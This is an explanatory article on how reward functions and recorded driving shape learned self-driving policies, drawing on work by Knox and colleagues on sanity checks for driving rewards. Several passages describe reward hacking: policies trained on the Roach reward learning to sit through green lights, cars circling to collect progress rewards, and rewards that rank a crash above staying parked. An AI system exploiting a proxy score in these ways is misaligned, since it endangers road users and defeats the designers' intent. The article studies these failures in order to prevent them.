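# Reward functions that track driving safety, and systematic bias in learned driving policies

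## Rewards, driving policies and safety outcomes

A self-driving car converts sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. In many current systems, a neural network makes or proposes these decisions, and engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. The learned function that turns observations into a planned path or a control action is called the *driving policy*. Its behaviour depends on the recorded driving it learned from and on the reward, a numerical score that it is trained to increase. A fault in either can make a car unsafe, and each has to be fixed separately.

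### Learning from recorded driving

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of a demonstrator, called the *expert* even when it is another program. If a person drives for twenty minutes while the car logs its observations and the driver's controls ten times a second, the log holds 12,000 pairs of a situation and an action. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version of imitation learning, adjusts the policy until its own action in each logged situation is close to the driver's. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) gives the quantity to minimise as E[(π(s) − a)²], the average squared difference between the policy's action π(s) and the expert's action a in each logged situation s.

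Imitation learning is appealing largely because it needs no crashes and no definition of good driving. But once the policy drives, small errors can grow. If it drifts twenty centimetres from the lane centre and the expert never did, the log holds no example of how to get back, so the next action is a little worse and the error grows. This is usually called covariate shift, because the situations the policy meets are no longer the ones it learned from. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which describes an experiment in a driving simulator, concludes that a low error on held-back recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving. One remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. According to *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, imitation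 learning is also limited because each logged scene contains only one future, even where several actions would have been fine.

### Learning from a score

*Reinforcement learning* lets the policy drive, usually in simulation, and grades what happens. The record of one drive, with every situation and action in order, is a *trajectory*, τ for short. A *reward function* R gives a number to each step of it, and the sum of those numbers is the *return* of the drive:

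G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

The same policy will not produce the same drive twice, because lights and traffic differ. Training therefore aims at the *expected return*, the average over all the drives that the policy π might produce:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The notation comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), which points out that J ranks policies and that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the ranking it works with. In practice, the algorithm runs many drives and then shifts the policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a crash in ten seconds weighs less than a crash now.

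For a concrete reward, NVIDIA offers a starter formula with AlpaGym, its open framework for training driving models in simulation. It multiplies progress by 1, a collision by −10, leaving the road by −5, and the distance from a reference path by −0.01, and adds the results. NVIDIA does not state the unit of progress, and the unit turns out to matter a good deal. Leave the small last term aside and compare three versions of the trip to the station, with two units chosen purely for illustration:

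| What happens | Return if progress is in kilometres | Return if progress is in hundreds of metres |
|---|---|---|
| The car arrives without incident | 10 | 100 |
| The car meets a blocked lane at kilometre 4 and waits until time runs out | 4 | 40 |
| The car squeezes past, hits a parked van and still arrives | 0 | 90 |

With kilometres, waiting beats hitting the van. With hundreds of metres the order flips, and nothing about the driving has changed.

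The *true reward* is the score that would rank drives exactly as the people affected would rank them. Nobody has written it down. Knox and colleagues count passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake, and they found no research on how to measure how well a given score matches those interests. Engineers instead train on a *proxy reward*, a formula that stands in for the true one.

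Proxies also differ in how they put their terms together. NVIDIA's starter adds them up, so enough progress can pay for a collision. The reward in *DriveZero* for a single step is

r = h + (1 − d) · (g + q₁·q₂·…·q₆ / 110)

Here h is the penalty for a hard safety event, d is 1 if such an event has just ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-off bonus for reaching the goal. The six q's are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort, and 110 is the number of steps in a simulated drive. Because the scores are multiplied together, a zero on any of them makes the driving-quality credit for that step zero.

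### How developers combine the two

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a de facto recipe in which a model first learns to imitate a very large body of logged human driving and is then fine-tuned, either on selected demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's guide follows the same order. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026), most training recipes still never let the model drive, though its own Alpamayo 2 Super has had a round of reinforcement learning.

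Two companies with cars on public roads also describe training their driving policies with rewards. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop, in which the policy earns rewards and penalties in simulation, and an outer loop, in which software flags poor driving in the fleet's logs and better alternatives become new training data. Waymo once relied heavily on data from manual driving, but its driverless mileage is now far greater than its manual mileage. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* reprints Tesla's release notes, which mention an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage and added rewards for "better proactive safety". Neither account includes the reward function or a figure for how much reinforcement learning contributed, so both are hard to compare with *OPTED* (2026), a research paper whose introduction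 says that nobody has yet demonstrated practical reinforcement learning of this kind at the scale needed for superhuman driving. The companies may be doing this without having shown it.

Other developers start with reinforcement learning. In *DriveZero*, a first policy starts from random weights, receives the exact positions of everything around it, and trains in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. A second policy, which has only camera input, then learns by imitating the first. Xiong and colleagues similarly use self-play, in which copies of one policy control every car in the simulation, and Mobileye also bases its driving policy on self-play. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add as little as thirty minutes of human driving. They fit a small imitation model to this data and penalise the self-play policy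 for straying from what that model would do.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* compares a policy's predictions with recorded drives, without letting the policy drive. On the trip to the station, it would check what the policy would do at each of the 12,000 logged moments, returning the car to the human's path each time, so the twenty-centimetre drift could not continue past one step. A *closed-loop test* lets the policy drive, in simulation or on the road, so its actions affect what happens next and the drift can continue.

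Some simulations fall in between, with the policy driving while all other traffic follows a recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replayed traffic to stepping into a video, since the other cars move but don't react. Cornelisse and colleagues test this way and have to count at-fault collisions separately, because a replayed car can run into the back of the test car.

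*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. For seven of them, it compared the distance between planned and recorded paths, an open-loop measure, with the Driving Score, a closed-loop measure from simulated routes. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with a better Driving Score. With only seven planners, that is indistinguishable from chance. Recomputing the correlation from the seven pairs printed in the paper gives about −0.14, which is weaker still. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven but the second-worst Driving Score.

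Open-loop scores that check the planned path for collisions and road edges track closed-loop performance much better. Across eight planners, the PDM Score from the NAVSIM benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop Driving Score. The sample is small, however, and there are exceptions. SafeDrive had the best collision-avoidance scores and ranked third on the PDM Score, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. Their explanation is not entirely convincing, because they also say that the protocol used for these eight results excludes slow driving from the Driving Score.

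### Training scores, test scores and harm on the road

The proxy reward is the score in training. Developers then grade the finished policy with some other score, and neither of the two is a count of people hurt. *DriveZero* is a good place to see them come apart. Its first policy trained on the formula above. The test of the camera policy was the PDM Score, which for one planned path is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

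with marks for no at-fault collision (NC), staying on the drivable surface (DAC), time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress (EP). The camera policy reached 95.3 and the human driver 94.8. That is a result about four-second paths in recorded scenes, and it would be a mistake to read it as fewer injuries. The human paths lose five points too, although they come from ordinary driving in which, presumably, hardly anyone came to harm.

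The Driving Score can rank a car that drives too slowly below one that hits a pedestrian. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for running a red light and, under one of the two protocols in use, 0.70 for each instance of driving too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that completes the ten kilometres scores 50 per cent if its only infraction is hitting one pedestrian, but 49 per cent if its only infractions are two instances of slow driving.

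Harm on the road means crashes and injuries. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports the company's own comparison of its driverless cars with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. Over more than 170 million miles to December 2025, the cars had between 82 and 92 per cent fewer crashes, depending on whether one counts those with airbag deployments, injuries or serious injuries. Producing these figures took a large fleet, and they do not show which of the last thousand steps a policy took in training was the bad one.

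Developers also have a reason to keep the training score separate from the test score. Waymo judges driving with a separate model, the Critic, so that its policy is not "grading its own homework". The separation looks partial, because in Waymo's earlier account the Critic also powers the reinforcement-learning loop, and the policy, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model. A blind spot in that model could therefore affect both training and testing. Expert human judgement and an independent onboard check are meant to catch errors that training and testing miss.

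To track harm, the training score must rank drives in the right order and lead the car to take the right amount of risk. The kilometre version of the starter reward ranks all three drives in the table correctly, but it encourages far too much risk. Suppose the car at the blocked lane might hit the van if it tries to squeeze past. Waiting earns 4. Squeezing past earns 10 if it works and 0 if the car hits the van, so with a collision probability of p it earns 10(1 − p) on average. This is more than 4 whenever p is below 0.6, so the car would learn to try the gap even with a 50% chance of a collision.

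The reward must also get order and risk right for the policies that training actually produces, which may drive unlike anything the designers have seen. Cornelisse and colleagues train with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward would rank most human drives fairly well, but they note that a policy could satisfy this kind of goal by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Checking the reward against human recordings would not reveal the problem, because people don't drive to their destinations that way. Knox and colleagues explain more generally that a quantity that only correlates with good driving, such as closeness to the lane centre, can stop correlating with it once training optimizes that quantity strongly. If this proxy rises while the true reward falls below its starting value, the result is called *reward hacking*.

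### Random error and systematic bias

In a made-up example, an expert leaves 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and the policy passes four cyclists by day and four at night. The policy's gap differs from the expert's by +20, −10, −20 and +10 centimetres by day, and by −40, −20, −50 and −30 centimetres at night. The daytime errors average zero, but the night-time errors average −35 centimetres. More recordings of the same kind would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

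This second pattern is a *systematic bias*, an error that recurs in the same direction in an identifiable kind of situation and does not average out with more data of the same sort. Random errors can also hurt people, but a bias is easy to miss because overall averages hide it. If only two passes in a hundred happen at night, the mean error over all hundred is 0.7 centimetres, which looks excellent. The policy might have learned this bias from an expert who also passed closer in the dark, from a log with hardly any night-time cyclists, or from a cue that accompanies the expert's steering without causing it (*causal confusion*).

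### Why reward and data are separate requirements

A sound reward will not necessarily remove such a bias. Reinforcement learning can only correct mistakes the policy makes in situations it meets during training. If the simulated scenes come from logs without night-time cyclists, the policy never incurs even a severe penalty for passing one too closely. Xiong and colleagues argue more generally that reinforcement learning in rendered simulators still depends on logged human driving, because it starts from an imitation-trained policy and developers rebuild the simulator from recorded scenes. *OPTED* adds that when the policy drives during training but human logs still supply the training targets, those targets become more biased the further the car strays from the logged path. For example, a recording of someone holding the lane doesn't show how to recover a car that is already halfway out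 of it.

Training in a simulator built from flawless recordings does not correct a bad reward function. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) discuss a case from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road and the reward function penalizes the car for not making progress. If the penalty is 0.1 points per second for waiting and 10 points for a collision, crashing is penalized less than waiting for more than 100 seconds.

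Human data can sometimes make up for what a reward leaves out, if it is part of the training objective. Cornelisse and colleagues left their bare reward unchanged and added the thirty minutes of human driving to the objective. On 10,000 held-out scenarios with replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. With only ten minutes of human driving, the at-fault collision rate still fell, to 1.4 per cent, but the rate of all collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, perhaps because ten minutes is too small a sample of how people drive.

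## Testing whether a reward function ranks drives correctly

Before training anything, a designer can test whether a reward function ranks drives correctly and allows the right amount of risk. The designer imagines a few drives that most people would rank the same way, calculates the return of each by hand, and checks whether the returns produce the same ranking. Knox and colleagues turned this idea into eight "sanity checks" and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Four of the checks only give warnings, while the other four can show that a reward is definitely flawed. These four check whether the reward ranks drives as people would, how much risk it allows, whether it rewards a manner of driving instead of a result, and whether trained policies have exploited a loophole in it.

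Knox and colleagues took 13 of the 19 publications from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, where they tried to include every relevant paper. The other six came from venues closer to automated driving. The team reconstructed the reward function in detail for ten of the 19, mostly by writing to the authors. All 19 date from 2020 or earlier, so newer reward functions need to be tested separately.

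### A crash against a parked car

The simplest test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second drive, so it should have the higher return, G. More generally, for any two drives A and B, G(A) should be lower than G(B) exactly when people like A less than B. One pair that breaks this rule shows that the reward is wrong somewhere, but not how much the error matters.

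Knox and colleagues could run this test on nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task, cars apparently could not collide). Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven belongs to a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that road standards should not apply to it. They had to assume speeds and route lengths, but the margins are wide. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 gives one point per metre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a full trip scores 1,003 points, the crash 501 and the parked car 0. That reward also penalises collision damage, but so lightly that wrecking the car completely lowers the return only as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

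Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, describe driving rewards as still generally hand-made combinations of terms for speed, lane tracking and collisions. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, moved away from that pattern, and their reward is short enough to test by hand. For each step it is

r = RC × (p₁·p₂·…) − T

Here RC is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. The p's are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the credit when the car commits lesser faults such as speeding. T is 1 if the car has just had a collision or run a red light, and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the drive.

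A faultless trip therefore earns 100, and an otherwise faultless trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49. The parked car earns 0 because the reward is multiplied by progress, and the car makes none. The reward fails the test because it ranks the crashed trip above the parked car. The crashed trip earns almost the same share of a full trip's reward as it did in 2017.

Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that a policy early in training does not lose points by starting to drive. A car that is already moving also has good reason to avoid the crash, because it would lose the 50 points it could still have earned. But when the car has a real option to wait, the reward can favour a dangerous move. In the earlier example of a lane blocked at kilometre 4 of 10, waiting leaves the car with 40 points. Squeezing past earns 100 if it works and 39 if the car hits the van, so with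 a collision probability of p it earns 100 − 61p on average. That is more than 40 whenever p is below about 0.98.

### How much risk a reward allows

To measure how much risk a reward allows, Knox and colleagues use an *indifference point*, the probability of success at which a gamble is worth exactly as much as not gambling. For a car that can either stay parked or set out and perhaps crash, it is the p that solves

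G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability that a trip succeeds. This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip on a 10 km route, that is one crash every 5.5 × 10 = 55 km. A policy that crashes once every 60 km therefore has a positive average return, and this reward ranks it above staying parked.

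The same calculation can work backwards from a safety target to find the crash penalty. One crash per million kilometres is one per 100,000 route lengths, or 99,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Each of those trips earns a reward of 10, so the crash penalty has to be 999,995. The penalty of 50 is too small by a factor of about 20,000.

Only two of the nine older rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so only these two have an indifference point at all. The more cautious one comes from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive. It charges 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second, which comes to more than 2,300 points at the system's average speed. But it also charges for time, so standing still until the time limit costs 120 points while a successful trip costs only about 31. The reward breaks even at 25 successful trips per crash, and as the trips are only 40 metres long,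 that is one crash per 1.02 km. (The appendix prints −515.71 as the return of the crash. This must be a slip, since the formula gives about −2,342 and the published break-even point matches that figure.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. The comparison is somewhat biased against the simulated cars because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police and a simulator may count every touch, but that seems unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

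*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward that passes the ordering test but has the same problem with risk. Its safety terms are +0.5 for reaching the goal, −3.5 for a collision and −0.75 for each step off the road. Leaving out the simulator's other terms, seven successful trips offset one crash.

| Reward | Success | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trips per crash at break-even |
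|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 10 | 0 | −50 | 5 |
| CARLA (2017) | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | none needed |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 25 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 0 | 49 | none needed |
| *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* | 0.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 7 |

The last column counts trips because the distance per crash depends heavily on the route. A reward that looks tolerable on long routes can allow reckless driving on short ones. Seven trips per crash means one crash per 75 km if a trip is 10 km long, but one per 750 metres if the simulated scene covers 100 metres.

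### The case against very large penalties

One objection to a crash penalty of about a million is that the car will learn not to move. Suppose the car crashes on one trip in ten early in training. With the penalty of 999,995, its average return per trip is about −99,990, compared with 0 for staying parked. Staying parked is the better choice at this skill level, so the car learns to do that and never collects the driving experience that would improve its policy.

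Some evidence supports this, though less than one might think. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that two baseline methods produced nearly stationary cars. The reward for one of them consisted only of a collision penalty. Nothing in it rewarded movement, so parking was the best policy whatever the size of the penalty. A third baseline is closer to the case in dispute. Its reward had weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for abrupt motion and 5 for collisions, and it drove comfortably but often too cautiously, which *DriveMind* attributes to the large safety penalties.

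Knox and colleagues reply that training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, as when developers first train it to imitate human driving. They add that no fixed penalty is lenient enough for a beginner and strict enough for a good driver. With a reward of 10 for success and −50 for a crash, driving has a positive expected reward once the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. Below that rate, the penalty no longer distinguishes a mediocre policy from one that shouldn't drive at all. A designer would have to keep raising the penalty as the policy improved, but the true reward describes what people want and shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives.

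Knox and colleagues propose fixing the true reward at the strict value and being lenient only temporarily. The collision penalty starts small and grows to its full size during training, so that the final policy is trained on the true reward. This seems right in principle, but they did not try it, and they leave showing that such rewards are trainable to future work. Training could also be hard because once a car crashes on only one trip in 100,000, most batches of training drives contain no crash, and the rare batch that does contain one would outweigh everything else.

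### Paying for a manner of driving

Such temporary help is an example of *reward shaping*, in which the learner receives the true reward plus an extra reward to make learning easier. Shaping is tempting in driving because most of what matters about a trip becomes clear only at the end, and a learner that gets no reward for ten minutes has trouble telling which actions were good. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, and considered two more arguable. The extra terms rewarded cars for keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes or not steering straight.

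All of these are hints about how to drive well, and each one is wrong in some situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

A car that gives up safety to stay centred in its lane gains nothing in return, because nobody cares about lane-centring for its own sake. One could object that any reward term can conflict with safety. A fuel-cost term, for example, gives the car a reason not to accelerate out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that people do care about fuel costs, so with the right weight, a trade between fuel and collisions can make the drive better overall.

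Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, the racing-game paper, said its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Shaping is still common. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found it across the roughly 100 CARLA papers they reviewed. The reward in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) includes a small bonus at every step for driving near the centre of the road. The paper also draws the collision weight at random between 0 and 1, which produces a family of rewards that a designer would have to check separately. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one policy with a simple reward and another with a heavily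 shaped one. The shaped reward also has six times the collision weight, so comparing the two policies would not isolate the effect of the shaping.

Jaeger and colleagues have better evidence on that question. They compared their reward with the one used by Roach, a popular CARLA planner. The Roach reward scores the car on how closely it matches a speed, position and heading that hand-written rules compute. With batches of 256 simulated steps per policy update, policies trained with the Roach reward averaged a Driving Score of 34 over five training runs, and those trained with theirs averaged 21. With batches of 1,024, the Roach average fell to 2 and theirs rose to 38. The result at 256 is less certain, because the spread between runs at that size was as large as 11 points for their reward. With 300 million simulated steps and still larger batches, their policy reached 64.

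Shaping helped in the smaller setting and hurt a lot in the larger one. A car can learn to drive without shaping, at least in a simulator that gives the policy exact information about the car's surroundings. The experiment does not show that a car can learn with a realistic crash penalty, because the reward that did so well here scores a halfway crash at 49.

### Shaping that keeps the ranking

One form of shaping is safe in a precise sense. The designer picks a *potential* Φ, any function that gives a number to each situation, and adds

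γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive that passes through s₀, s₁, …, s_T, with later steps discounted as usual, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the drive never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as long as Φ is bounded. If the drive ends, the designer sets the potential of the final situation to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the car started and not on what it did. This shifts the expected return of every policy that starts from the same place by the same amount, so the ranking of those policies doesn't change.

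For an example without discounting, let Φ be the number of kilometres of the route the car has completed. The car gains a point for each kilometre. When the drive ends, the potential drops to zero and the car loses all the points it gained this way. A successful 10 km trip gains and loses 10 points, a trip that crashes halfway gains and loses 5, and the parked car gains and loses none. The learner gets feedback at every kilometre, but no drive's total changes. An ordinary progress bonus omits the final deduction, so a crash halfway can score higher than staying parked.

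The same cancellation removes a well-known loophole, in which a car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. A car that returns to an earlier position also returns to the same Φ, so it gains nothing from the loop. A reward for each step near the lane centre cannot be written as a change in potential, because a car standing still at the centre would keep collecting the reward while its potential stayed the same.

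Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that potential-based shaping preserves the full ranking of drives of unlimited length, not only the best policy. The guarantee holds only if the drives have the same distribution of starting situations. Otherwise, some potential function will reverse the order of a pair. When the guarantee does hold, shaping also preserves any errors in the ranking, such as placing a crash above a parked car.

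### Loopholes and warning signs

Some flaws in a reward function show up only after training, when the policy does something nobody wanted. Knox and colleagues suggest editing the recorded drive as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the unedited drive has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

Jaeger and colleagues give an example in which some policies trained with the Roach reward learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are red for long periods and green for short ones, so a car could stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policies eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still drove unusually slowly towards green lights. Knox and colleagues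 found no catastrophic loophole in the papers they surveyed, and suspect that designers had already noticed the worst ones and adjusted their reward functions to remove them.

Tuning a reward by trial and error is one of the four warning signs. Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time the designers used. Longer training or a different town could bring out behaviour they never saw. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and when an observed drive changes the designer's mind about which outcomes matter.

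Two more warning signs are leaving out something that matters and counting something twice. A reward function that rewards progress but omits passenger comfort does not penalize violent braking. One with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs penalizes the same damage twice.

The last warning sign is an incomplete description. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely gave the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step in full. This still happens. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 40 points for a crash and gives one point per unit of forward progress, but omits the size of the bonus for finishing and the length of the route. Readers therefore cannot work out how much risk the reward allows, though they can tell that a car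 that keeps to its lane centre for more than 40 units and then crashes scores higher than one that stays parked.

### Scoring the whole ranking

Muslimani and colleagues propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* to show which of two imperfect rewards is closer to what people want, which a pass-or-fail check cannot do. A person ranks some drives, or some mixtures of drives with stated probabilities. The designer then checks whether the reward puts each pair the person compared in the same order. If P pairs agree, Q disagree and there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

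Ties need more care. Let X be the number of pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking. The person then has a strict preference on P + Q + X pairs, and the reward separates P + Q + Y. The coefficient divides by the geometric mean of these two counts:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Statisticians know this as Kendall's tau-b.

The earlier example gave returns of 10 for success, 0 for parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, the mix, is a policy that succeeds on 90 per cent of trips and crashes on the other 10 per cent. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks the options as success, mix, parked, crash. Most people would rather leave the car parked than take a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so their order is success, parked, mix, crash. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs of options and disagree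 on parked against the mix, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

When the penalty grows to −90, the mix returns 0 and ties with the parked car, so the score is 5/√(6 × 5) ≈ 0.91. At −91, the score is 1. Yet a reward with that penalty still breaks even at about nine successful trips per crash, or one crash per 96 km on a 10 km route. The coefficient can reveal such a tolerance for risk only if the list includes a gamble that the reward ranks wrongly. For a car that should crash once in a million kilometres, the list would need gambles with very small crash probabilities, which people may find hard to rank.

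The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. If a person ranks twelve drives, there are 66 pairs, and a reward that gets only one of them wrong scores 0.97, even if that pair is the drive that crashed and the one where the car stayed parked.

Still, the score detects ranking errors that a comparison of best drives misses. Jaeger and colleagues note that their reward has the same optimum as the Driving Score, a completed route without infractions. But in the four-option example, their reward ranks both the mix and the certain crash above the parked car, so two pairs are in the wrong order and the score is 0.33. The order of imperfect drives matters a lot while a policy is still learning, because it produces few perfect ones.

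### Does the coefficient help in practice?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. They used a small game called Hungry-Thirsty rather than a driving task. In the game, an agent on a four-by-four grid looks for food and water and tries to spend as little time hungry as possible. The participants saw a ranking of 12 recorded games, supposedly made by an expert, and repeatedly had to choose the better of two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked games, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a chart of the two rankings was added. With the coefficient, they also rated the work as less demanding and took roughly half as long, but the time difference was not statistically significant and leaves out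 the time an expert would need to rank the games.

The study's design made the task easier than it would be for driving. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, and the experimenters used the same measure to decide which reward had trained the better agent. The coefficient therefore gave participants a summary of what they had to predict. Driving has no such measure, so the ranking would have to come from people, who may disagree or be mistaken.

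*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) applies the coefficient to a realistic racing game. A language model wrote candidate rewards, and the coefficient was meant to filter out the bad ones before full training, which takes about ten days per agent in this game. A vision-language model supplied the preferences by comparing pairs of trained agents. It agreed with human judges 74 per cent of the time, close to the 79 per cent at which the judges agreed with one another.

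Ma and colleagues then checked whether a reward with a higher coefficient produced the agent that the model preferred. The coefficient's predictions were comfortably better than guessing only when it was calculated from about 100 preferences. Their system had collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably not helped much. Even 100 may be too few, because they tested the predictions on all 400 preferences from their experiments, including those used to calculate the coefficient. This overlap grows with the sample size, which could account for some of the improvement.

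Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 ranked games gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. This conflicts less with the result above than it seems to, because 12 ranked games contain 66 pairs, which is not that far from the other study's number. The studies also tested different things, and a small sample can give a stable estimate of the coefficient even if the coefficient predicts training results poorly. Neither study shows how many comparisons a driving reward would need, given the many kinds of road and rare events it must cover. A later section covers using the coefficient to train a reward.

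### Putting every outcome in money

Rankings show that the weights are wrong, but the designer still has to find better ones. This is hard partly because the terms have different units, and it isn't obvious how many minutes of delay equal one hard stop. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in a currency. The return of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects, and the terms would need no weights.

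Deaths already have a dollar figure, the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure in 2020 and has since revised its guidance.

If a 10 km trip is worth a total of $10 to everyone involved after all other costs, the reward based on the 2020 figure breaks even at one death per 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million km, counting no other harm. A later figure would change this distance in proportion. Measuring harm in dollars also allows a larger penalty for a fatal crash than for a scratched door, which a single collision penalty does not. The earlier example's penalty of about a million, if taken as dollars, would be right if roughly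 one crash in twelve killed someone and the others cost nothing.

Other outcomes, such as progress along the route, are much harder to value. A taxi that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest cover the same share of the route on average, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. How much a passenger loses by being dropped off early also depends on the errand. Someone going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack, and the car usually has no way to detect which.

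The penalties for breaking the law include fines, time lost in court and perhaps time in prison, and lawbreaking also burdens the police and other people. The collision term may already include some of these effects. To measure comfort, a company could ask passengers to rate each ride, though ratings are biased and a nuisance to collect. Whether passengers book again may be a better measure.

The value of a statistical life puts a price on small changes in risk, so it gives little guidance on what a car should do when someone's death is nearly certain. It is also based on what people will pay for safety, and poorer people can pay less, so a designer has to decide whether to use the same figure for everyone. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving system trained on a reward measured in money, and they offer the idea as a starting point for research.

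## What happens when a policy is optimised for an imperfect reward

Sanity checks cover only the drives a designer thinks of. During training, the policy tries millions of others and learns to repeat whatever scores highest. A reward can rank ordinary drives correctly and still produce a policy that drives badly, because the policy ends up in situations where nobody has checked that the reward matches what people want.

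### The motorway merge

The usual example is a simulated motorway merge that Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied in 2022. Most of the cars simulate human driving. A learned policy sets the acceleration of a few others, which are meant to keep traffic moving as cars join from an on-ramp.

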